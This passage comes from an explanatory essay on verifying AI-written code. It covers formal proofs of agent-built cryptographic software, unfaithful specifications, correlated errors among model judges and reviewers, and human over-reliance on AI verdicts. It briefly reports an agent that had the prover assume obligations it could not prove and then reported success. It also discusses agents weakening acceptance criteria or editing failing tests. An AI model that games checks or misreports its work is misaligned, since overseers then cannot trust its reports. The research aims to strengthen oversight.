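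Yin argues that completeness is possible only for properties someone can specify formally, and only within a domain declared in advance. "Polynomial equations of degree four or less with real coefficients" qualifies, because anyone can tell whether an equation belongs before trying to solve it. "Whatever the solver can solve" doesn't, because it would make the claim circular. For open-ended questions about the world, such as whether a diagnosis is right, Yin thinks a check can at most establish correctness against evidence. The appendicitis score Yin tried can cover every combination of its eight inputs, but it can't rule out an illness those inputs don't describe.

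Part of this claim is true by definition. An auditor who compares every charge on the bank's list for March with the company's orders is checking real events, and misses no charge on the list. Yin would say, fairly, that the auditor has formalised a fragment of the world. But then any part of the world that someone can put in a finite list counts as formal, which makes the claim much weaker. The auditor's check still can't show that the bank's list contains every charge.

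The top levels of Yin's scale also require a system that can always decide the property, which is more than completeness needs. Fermat's Last Theorem is a completeness result. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2, so nobody has missed one. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, but one checkable proof was enough to settle this case. The requirement for a formal statement is better justified, since proving that no possibility is missing requires first defining what counts as a possibility.

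### What proof covered in agent-written security software

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes about 78,000 lines of security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada designed for proof. The software includes encryption routines, secure network protocols and a messaging client. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the work but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs. SPARK's prover verified 49,280 proof obligations, which are conditions that must hold for the code to be correct, such as an index staying inside its array.

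The proofs covered different properties for different parts of the code, which that total doesn't show. For the standard hash functions, AES encryption and the X25519 key exchange, they showed functional correctness, meaning that the code computes what a mathematical model prescribes. For the network protocols and the post-quantum schemes (encryption and signatures designed to withstand quantum computers), they showed little more than that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows and reads outside an array, so a program that computes the wrong key without such errors would still pass.

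Two defects got past the proofs. One was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. The agent's encoder always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code satisfied every proof obligation and matched the published test values for the smallest version. The test values for the larger versions exposed the fault.

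The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The standard derives each session key by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third. The opening handshake appeared to work because it doesn't use the derived keys. Decryption failed on the first encrypted packet that the agent's program exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and this revealed the fault.

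The study lists FrodoKEM as proved free of run-time errors only, so the proofs included no formal statement of what the encoder should compute. Philipp presents the encoder as a case of a correct proof of a wrong specification, but both defects look more like missing specifications. Philipp relies on human reviewers to compare specifications with the standard, yet a reviewer who reads each written line for mistakes could approve them all without noticing that a specification is missing. Philipp's suggestion that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications would address this problem better, because both defects would then show up as failed proofs.

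Nobody knows how many other defects remain. The agents also wrote many of the tests, and Philipp did not audit those separately.

### Whether a formal statement says what its author meant

A formal specification can itself be wrong. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to sort a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A verifier can prove that a program meets this specification even if the program always returns an empty list, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. The paper's benchmark includes 182 program contracts that don't match their English descriptions, and the verifier accepts the code for all of them. The benchmark's design required this, so the number isn't an error rate, but it does show that a successful proof is no evidence against this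 kind of mistake.

How often models make such mistakes depends on the task. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal specifications for 581 programming-competition problems. They made the specifications executable and tested whether each accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected the rest. Competitors had written some of the test inputs to break other people's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8 per cent of problems and the other frontier models on 51 to 58 per cent. Newer models probably do better, but the models tested often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code.

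Research mathematics is harder to translate. In *FormalTCS* (2026), experts revised 31 per cent of the formal theorem statements that models had drafted, but only 15 per cent of the formal proofs. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) reports that training a model on examples from real Lean projects raised the share of its statements that agreed with the projects' own from 30 to 39 per cent.

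Human experts also make mistakes when formalising statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main results of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed each one in depth. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50, and found that in another seven the published theorem itself lacked a necessary assumption, usually a trivial one. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40 per cent of the formal statements in miniF2F, an older benchmark of competition problems.

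A model that is given the code may also copy the code's mistakes into the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, had models write specifications from a requirement in ordinary language and a C program that might be wrong. A wrong program should fail when checked against a faithful specification. The study could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs. When a wrong program passed, it was usually because the specification described what the code did instead of what was required.

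By their counts, 25.2 per cent of correct programs and 3.7 per cent of wrong ones passed specifications written by GPT-5.5, so a pass multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 7. With GPT-5.4-mini the figures were 14.6 and 9.2 per cent, a factor of only 1.6. The models ran without extended reasoning, which may have lowered their scores.

A model can also make the opposite error and translate a false statement into a true one, which *FaithformBench* (2026) describes as "silent correction". If the purpose is to check someone's argument, this hides the original mistake, because the proof checker accepts the corrected step.

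Model judges catch many of these errors, but not reliably. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, a model judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that running the specification revealed. Amster and colleagues' tool has one model describe the formal statement in English without seeing the original request, and a second model compare that description with the request. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements, its accuracy was 88 to 93 per cent, against 80 to 84 for a single model shown both the request and the formal statement. Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer faithful statements. On Lean, the tool passed 11.6 per cent of the unfaithful statements, while a single model with the same hints about what to look for passed 4.1 per cent, so the simpler method might be better for a release gate.

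Judges also have trouble noticing what they have assumed. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, removed the surrounding text from 85 pairs of informal and formal statements, which made it impossible to tell whether the statements in each pair matched. GPT-6 Astra identified this problem in 28 per cent of cases. In the rest it gave a definite verdict, which required an assumption about the missing text. When given the original text and a version that reversed the right answer, it judged both correctly in 97 per cent of cases, so it could apply the assumptions it was given.

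*Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct. Users can fill this role without reading formal logic. The paper describes TiCoder, which generates tests from a user's request to clarify what the user wants, and reports that the system raised correct evaluation of AI-written code from 40 to 84 per cent. For the payment service, the user might only have to decide whether a repeat request the next morning should produce a second charge.

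### Declaring the scope of a check

A checker can report its scope with its verdict by listing what it ran, what it assumed and what it did not examine. The declaration for the payment service might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Run | 2,000 generated sequences of payments, timeouts and retries, on one server with one database. After each sequence, the checker compared stored transactions with orders. |
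| Assumed | Shops reuse the key when they retry. The database saves each transaction completely or not at all. |
| Not examined | Simultaneous retries on different servers, refunds, and behaviour under heavy load. |

Sion and April propose a report that does this for each requirement. It gives no overall trust score because they see no empirical basis for combining such different evidence into one number. Philipp publishes a similar list for the SPARK collection. The list includes the match between the specification and the standard, the random number source, and the compiler. The compiler is included because the proofs concern the source code, but the computer runs the compiler's output.

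The list of assumptions should also include the checker and its version. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear checked. With a record of versions, people would know which results to run again. The list also has to include assumptions that the agent adds. In Philipp's study, an agent that couldn't prove some obligations made the prover assume them and reported success, and a human reviewer caught it.

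A declaration of scope helps only if people see it alongside the verdict. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Cryspen, which develops one of the libraries, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that not all of its code is verified, but someone who sees only the label "formally verified" wouldn't learn that.

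Nobody can list omissions that never occurred to them, so the last row of the table will always be incomplete. The first row makes up for much of this if it states exactly what the checker ran, because readers can then treat everything else as unexamined. For example, "proved free of run-time errors" does not cover the order of the items in an SSH key, although nobody had that mistake in mind. A reader who knows how the company's servers are set up can compare that setup with the first row and find omissions that the checker's author missed.

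This doesn't work for assumptions. The payment tests also rely on the server's clock, the processor and many other things, and they still depend on any that the list omits. Some of these assumptions will be discovered only when they fail. Sion and April would turn each such failure into a new requirement or an open question for the next check.

Comparing two reviewers' findings can sometimes give an estimate of how many faults a check has missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the faults the first one found, so perhaps half of all the faults. That would make 30 in total, 5 of which neither reviewer found. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same faults, because their lists then overlap more. Running the same model again is unlikely to solve this. Feng and colleagues gave each model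 three attempts at finding the defects in formal statements, and on average the three attempts left nearly two thirds of the defects unfound.

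## Independence and shared errors

If the payment company doubts its tests, it could have the agent review its own code, ask a second model for another review, and have an engineer read both reviews. Even if all three approve, their agreement may provide little more evidence than one approval. If the agent and the second model misunderstand retries in the same way, both will approve the code that causes the double charge, and the engineer may accept their explanation.

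### Control and shared errors

"Independent" has two meanings. Organisational independence depends on who appoints, pays and can overrule the checker. Statistical independence depends on whether the checker misses the faults that the generator makes, or that another checker misses, more often than chance would predict.

Standards for critical software mostly specify who controls the checkers. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware (IEEE, 2025), divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Roughly, this means the checkers did not build the product, do not report to the people who did, and do not depend on them for money. The US National Academies describe independence as the freedom to work without interference, and warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut verification when they need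 more of it.

Two recent proposals adapt these ideas to agents. Sion and April would keep the builder's conversation and tests from the verifier, prevent the builder's control program from starting, configuring or stopping the verifier, and avoid rewarding the verifier for a passing result. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) would prevent an agent that proposes a change to a chip design from weakening the acceptance criteria or turning an inconclusive result into a pass. Such rules stop an agent from editing a failing test until its code passes, but a separate checker can still make the same mistake as the agent. Wang says explicitly that the rules don't imply statistical independence.

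Ghanem argues that a separate organisation is no longer good evidence of separate errors, because two firms with different managers and budgets can license the same model. Conversely, a proof checker running on the agent's own machine has errors unrelated to the agent's, but the agent may be able to skip the check.

Much of the AI review on GitHub has neither kind of independence. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests that coding agents wrote between January 2024 and April 2026. AI products reviewed at least 248,641 of them. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (4,773 had both kinds of review). A different product may still run on the same underlying model, so the 45,269 figure may overstate how often a different model did the review.

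### Programs written apart that fail together

Long before language models, engineers tried to make errors independent by having several teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, all the versions run at once and a majority vote decides the output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

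Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption on a large scale in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

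The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs, a tenth as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared university doesn't explain them. The programmers had made the same mistakes in the same difficult parts of the task. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the task used. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two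 or more programs.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails, and they warned that one small program may not represent others. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The result also matters in practice because engineers had proposed accepting an output whenever two versions agreed, and differential testing misses errors that the versions share.

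*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI programmers. Five coding-agent systems, running 23 models between them, produced 48 programs, in three languages, that passed a screen of 200 tests. On a million test inputs, 27 of the programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

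Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. The task asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this one looks more like a shared gap in knowledge of geometry, much like the students' mistakes.

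Ron and colleagues also formed every possible trio of programs and let each vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they take as strong evidence for the method. Much of that drop came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Voting removed errors peculiar to one program, but the trios that failed at all did so on 416 inputs on average, roughly as many as a typical faulty program, because two of their members had made the same mistake.

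Results on a wider range of tasks are less favourable to voting. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 problems. Majority voting achieved less than half of the improvement that would be expected if failures were independent, and no combination of models beat the best single model. However, programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model.

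### What shared misses cost

Suppose two checks each miss 20 per cent of the faults in the payment service. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. In general, if each check misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, then:

P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

The second term is the covariance of the two misses. With m = 0.2 and r = 0.5, both checks miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 per cent of faults, three times as many as under independence. The second check then misses 60 per cent of the faults that the first misses, compared with 20 per cent of all faults. At r = 1, the second check catches none of the faults that the first misses.

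Misses can be correlated even if neither party influences the other. The statisticians Eckhardt and Lee explained this in the 1980s by noting that some inputs are hard for everyone, and Ghanem applies their model to a generator and its checker. Let b be the probability that the generator makes a fault on a given requirement, and t the probability that the checker misses it. Averaged over requirements, the share on which a fault escapes is:

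P(escape) = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Suppose half of the company's requirements are easy and half are hard. The agent makes a fault in 2 per cent of the easy ones and 18 per cent of the hard ones. The checker misses 5 per cent of faults in the easy ones and 35 per cent in the hard ones. The two rates average 10 and 20 per cent across the halves, so multiplying them gives an undetected fault in 2 per cent of requirements. The true figure is 3.2 per cent, because the agent makes most of its faults in the hard requirements, where the checker misses more of them.

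Ghanem argues that a common origin makes this worse, because a model tends to accept the same patterns it tends to write. Ghanem measures the effect by dividing the checker's miss rate on the generator's own faults by its miss rate on faults planted independently. In the example, these rates are 32 and 20 per cent, so the ratio is 1.6. A ratio of 1 means independence. A higher ratio means that a mutation score, or any other test with planted faults, overstates how well the check catches the generator's own faults.

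### How much a panel of judges is worth

Teams often ask several model judges and take a vote. The same reasoning gives the number of independent judges that such a panel is worth. Score each judge 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let v be the variance of that score. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the variance of the panel's mean score is:

[kv + k(k − 1)rv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

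The sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. For n independent judges the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

When r is 0, n equals k, and when r is 1, n equals 1. For any positive r, n never exceeds 1/r, no matter how many judges are on the panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between errors was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent judges. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. In simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about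 94 per cent. On two further sets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only about 91 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost certainly have been right. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

These figures probably overstate the shared mistakes. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct and deliberately included many items the annotators disagreed on. If nine models share a defensible minority reading, the calculation counts it as nine matching errors.

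In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges. Three frontier models from different providers, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a higher correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

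The majority vote of the three frontier judges was nevertheless right on 93.3 per cent of the same 400 pairs, against 60.3 per cent for the ten open judges (counting ties as errors). The effective number measures how much the judges repeat each other. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict a panel's accuracy or mean that three or four judges could replace the ten. It does help in deciding how confident to be in a result. In samples of 100 pairs from one category, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference 79 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a test that counted each pair once.

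The average correlation between the errors of frontier and open judges was only 0.07. Adding five open judges to a panel of six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, still below that of the three frontier judges alone. Adding judges with independent errors is of limited use when they make many more errors than the existing judges.

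Multiple-choice tests also provide evidence that good models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

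Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can agree on wrong answers more often than chance without having had similar training. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce this pattern, because two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. Shared errors can still distort the results when one model judges others. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, and this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because any wrong answer they shared with it counted as correct.

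Using judges of different designs may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with "decision models", which return probabilities over permitted answers and write no reasoning. On the errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently, the ordinary judges gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0 per cent of their verdicts, when 50.3 per cent would be expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. As a result, sending uncertain cases to an ordinary judge raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, though it did save money. Here too, some of the shared errors may be departures from the human raters' conventions, since Jev and every ordinary judge marked more harshly than the raters on most of the graded scales.

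Static analysers, fuzzers and proof checkers are very different from language models. They don't learn from the text that shaped the generator, so Ghanem expects their errors to be independent of the generator's for the faults they cover. Their weakness is scope. For example, a check that only looks for crashes will miss code that charges a customer twice.

### Four ways to separate a reviewer from the generator

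A reviewer and a generator can share more than a model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence.

| Kind | What it requires | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work. | The reviewer gets the code without the agent's reasons for it. |
| Time | The reviewer has no memory of earlier rounds of review. | A new session reviews the code once, not for the third time. |
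| Structure | The reviewer is not subordinate to the generator. | The reviewer is not a helper that takes orders from the coding agent. |
| Model | The reviewer is a different model, usually from another developer. | Another company's model reviews the code. |

Song then tested whether using a different model as the reviewer helps. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each of these 30 pieces contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model reviewed the work under four conditions, and three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) reviewed it under two conditions each. Each piece was reviewed three times under each condition, for a total of 900 sessions.

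In the main comparison, one Claude review in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both reviews caught 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7 per cent. Two Claude reviews, each in a fresh session, together found 64, or 42.7 per cent. The difference is 14 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 22 points.

The two models' errors were not independent. If they had been, the models would have shared about 24 findings and found 96 errors between them. The gain also reflects the strength of the second reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, while the other two Claude runs found only 37 and 29. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces of work where every session had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could easily be chance.

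Using a different model as the reviewer was not enough by itself to improve the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 24.0 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent for a fresh Claude session, although the difference wasn't significant. Outside reviewers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. These made up about 9 per cent of their false alarms, based on a keyword search, and the most common was a claim that a real tool or feature did not exist.

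The other kinds of independence had mixed results. A review in a fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than one in the original conversation, but the difference was not significant. A second round of review in the same session scored 21.7 per cent, significantly worse than the fresh session. This suggests that asking the agent to "check again" may do more harm than good, at least with that model.

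The headline result needs caution for other reasons. It compares the best result from mixed pairs with the best from Claude pairs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 per cent of the errors, and Claude pairs found between 30.0 and 42.7 per cent. An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, partly by comparing keywords with descriptions in Korean. Twenty of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, so the matcher may have missed errors they found. Song also excluded one Claude run that might not have been genuine model output, and nobody can check the remaining Claude records against the raw output because it wasn't kept.

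### A fresh context with the same model

Sion and April ran a stricter comparison and registered their two main hypotheses in advance. A coding agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote its own tests. Then a verifier in a fresh context wrote separate tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The verifier used the same model as the coding agent in one condition and GPT-5.5 in another. Each service had five runs.

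Because the agent's finished programs were all correct, the researchers evaluated the tests on 46 faulty versions of the services, each with one deliberate change to a correct program. The table shows the average percentage of these faults that each set of tests detected.

| Service | Builder's own tests | Same model, fresh context | Other provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and payments | 77.1 | 92.9 | 72.9 |
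| Room booking | 84.7 | 100.0 | 91.8 |
| Equipment loans | 93.3 | 93.3 | 90.7 |
| All 46 faults | 85.1 | 95.4 | 85.1 |

The fresh-context verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, with 34 ties. It also did better than the other provider's model on 13 faults and worse on none. Both differences were significant.

The builder had interpreted the specifications correctly. It wrote the right code for subtle cases but didn't test them, so these results don't show that a fresh context corrected a misunderstanding. For example, the builder's tests never caught the two faults that tied a payment key or a page marker to a login session instead of a user, while the fresh-context tests caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

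The comparison also can't separate the effect of a fresh context from the effect of extra work. The verifier was dedicated to testing, worked in two stages and could add tests to catch altered versions of the program that its first tests had missed. This took about 126,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run. The builder had no similar chance to improve its tests. The company might get some of the same benefit by having its agent spend the same effort on more tests in the original conversation.

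Some of the extra tests failed on correct programs. All 15 finished programs were correct, but a simple rule that blocked a program if any test failed would have blocked 14 of them using the fresh-context verifier's tests, 4 using the other provider's, and none using the builder's own.

Most of these false blocks came from a defect in the harness, the program that ran the tests. The harness called every test without arguments, so any test written to run with several sets of inputs failed on every program, including the correct reference. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had counted as invalid. The builder revealed it by replying, when told of a failure, that the test had run without its arguments.

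After the researchers ran those tests properly, the rule still blocked 8 of the 15 programs based on the fresh-context evidence, but none based on the other provider's evidence. Only 0.7 to 2.3 per cent of the verifiers' tests had a wrong expected result, but one failure was enough to block a program. Detection rates changed little.

The harness defect was a shared error. All the verifiers' tests went through the same program, so using a different model could not protect against it. The payment company would have the same problem if its three reviewers all relied on one broken test server.

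### Whether a different model helps

Song found that adding a second reviewer model from another provider helped, while Sion and April found that replacing a verifier with another provider's model did not. The results are compatible, partly because adding a model is a different change from replacing one. Sion and April did not report what their two verifiers would have found together.

Neither experiment can separate the effect of using a different provider from the effect of the reviewer's capability. GPT-5.4 was the strongest reviewer in Song's study, so its contribution may have come from its capability. In Sion and April's study, GPT-5.5 detected fewer faults than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and used only about 70,000 tokens per run, so weaker or less thorough work may have hidden any benefit from different training.

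Both experiments used planted faults, so neither measured whether a model is especially likely to miss its own natural mistakes, which is the main reason to have a different model check its work. According to Song's logs, the generator model planted the errors on instruction, and in Sion and April's study the builder made no errors of its own.

An experiment could measure whether models miss more of their own faults by having two models both build and review. Suppose model A misses 20 per cent of the faults in its own work and 15 per cent in B's, while model B misses 30 per cent in its own work and 25 per cent in A's. Each model misses 5 points more of its own faults than of the other's. But B still misses more of A's faults than A does, because B is the weaker reviewer. Someone who tested only B on A's work would conclude that using a different model doesn't help, even though each model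 is worse at finding its own faults.

The useful number for the payment company is the share of the first reviewer's missed faults that a second reviewer catches. On this measure, a weaker reviewer that makes different errors from the first can beat a stronger one that makes the same errors. The company can estimate this share from faults it eventually discovered, without knowing why the two reviewers differ.

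### When the checker is a person

People learn from different experience than models do, and an engineer at the payment company may know things about customers and banks that the agent never saw. Ghanem therefore expects a person's errors to overlap less with a model's than another model's would, but treats this as something to measure rather than assume. Part of the evidence is that small image changes that reliably fool a classifier have little effect on people, though classifying images is very different from reviewing code. Kohli's figures suggest that people also repeat each other's errors less than models do. The effective numbers for human annotators on the three sets were 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. However, this comparison favours the annotators because they also supplied the right answers.

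A person can lose this independence by reading the AI's account first. Ghanem cites a controlled study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Ghanem attributes this to people adopting the assistant's assumptions along with its output.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitoring an automated system that is usually right stop checking it properly. This happened to experts as well as novices, and training and instructions did not stop it. They became attentive again when the system's reliability varied. These studies predate today's coding agents, so they are better evidence that overreliance happens than of how much it happens when an engineer reads an agent's explanation of its own code.

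A simple model shows how seeing an AI's verdict first could weaken an engineer's review. Suppose the AI and the engineer each miss 20 per cent of faults, independently if they work apart. The engineer instead sees the AI's verdict first and accepts it without checking half of the time. When the AI misses a fault, the engineer misses it too in 50 per cent of cases by deferring, and in another 10 per cent by making a separate mistake. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 per cent of all faults, the same as two checks with a correlation of 0.5. The engineer's own miss rate is still 20 per cent, so measuring the engineer alone would not reveal the problem.

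Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can reduce this. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues that Ghanem describes, people who had to do so relied less on the answer. The engineer could write down what the database should contain after a retry, and only then read the agent's explanation.

The company could also measure how often its engineers defer to the AI reviewer. It would plant faults that the reviewer misses, then show some engineers the code with the AI's approval and others the code alone. If engineers miss 20 per cent of these faults without the approval and 60 per cent with it, they are deferring about half the time, since (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

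## Feedback latency and what happens while one waits

An engineer's review of the payment service may be the most independent check the company can get, but the result may take days to arrive. This delay is called feedback latency, and it includes the time the check waits in a queue, the time it takes to run, and the time someone needs to interpret the result. A test can fail in a second, but an engineer may then spend an hour working out whether the code or the test is wrong.

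Some faults add a further delay because they appear only in use. If the service charges a customer twice only when two retries reach different servers at the same moment, nothing may go wrong until the first busy sale. Even then, the company may not find out until a customer reads a bank statement. Faster computers and more reviewers don't shorten this delay unless they find the fault some other way.

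### From milliseconds to months

Type checks are among the quickest. Astral, which makes the type checker ty, reports that ty updates its results in 4.7 milliseconds after an edit to PyTorch, a large machine-learning library. Checking a whole package takes longer. *Python Type Checker Comparison*, published by the makers of the rival checker Pyrefly, reports that Pyrefly takes 4.8 seconds to check the numerical library numpy and Pyright takes 70.9 seconds.

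Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, timed the test suites used to check agents' repairs to real software. The suite for Requests, a Python library for web requests, took a median of 672 seconds, or about 11 minutes, while other runs failed in under a second. The median across both groups was 1.9 seconds, which doesn't represent either group well.

Human review often takes days. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) measured how long changes took to merge in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running language models. In the third period it covers, the median was 1.04 days for vLLM and 0.62 days for SGLang, but the slowest tenth of changes took more than 16.8 and 14.3 days, respectively. These times include any rewriting between rounds of review.

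Physical tests can be delayed for months while the object to be tested is made. A finished chip, for example, can't be tested until its silicon wafer has been fabricated. Wang cites a 2021 industry account that put wafer fabrication at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

### How long agent-written changes wait

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked pull requests in public projects that use coding agents. The median time to merge an agent-written change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. For human-written changes it rose from about 5 hours to 8.

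The short merge times for agents partly reflect missing reviews. In the data behind *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), 57.7 per cent of the agent changes that merged did so within six minutes of creation. Merged agent changes that drew a review or comment, including from a bot, took a median of 2.2 hours.

Estimates of the share of agent-written changes that no person reviews vary widely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4 per cent of 33,596 agent-written changes, and no recorded human involvement in review for 84 per cent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of merged agent changes without human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to about 12 per cent in February 2026, close to the 14 per cent for human-written changes.

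The two studies cover different projects and periods, and Duma and colleagues also counted changes that nobody merged. They could not detect when a maintainer read a change and approved it without comment. In projects with both agent and human authors, they found recorded human participation in 30.1 per cent of agent-written changes and 30.8 per cent of human-written ones, so the 84 per cent figure reflects which projects use agents as much as how people treat agents' code.

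The newer figure of 12 per cent also includes reviews by the person who told the agent to write the code. Averaged across projects over the whole period, that person was the only human in the discussion for 40.1 per cent of agent changes. Someone else took part in about a quarter of the changes.

Times to merge also leave out rejected work, so a team that reports only those times can look much faster than it is. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found that projects had merged 57 per cent of the closed changes in which agents tried to speed up software, so a median time to merge would leave out the other 43 per cent. For chip design, Wang proposes measuring the time from the request for a change to its acceptance, and keeping in the statistics the requests that never succeed.

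### Why a nearly full queue is so slow

Suppose one reviewer at the payment company can handle 10 changes a day and 8 arrive on an average day. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, a change takes half a day on average from arrival to verdict. If arrivals rise by 19 per cent, to 9.5 a day, that average quadruples to two days.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

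wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × s

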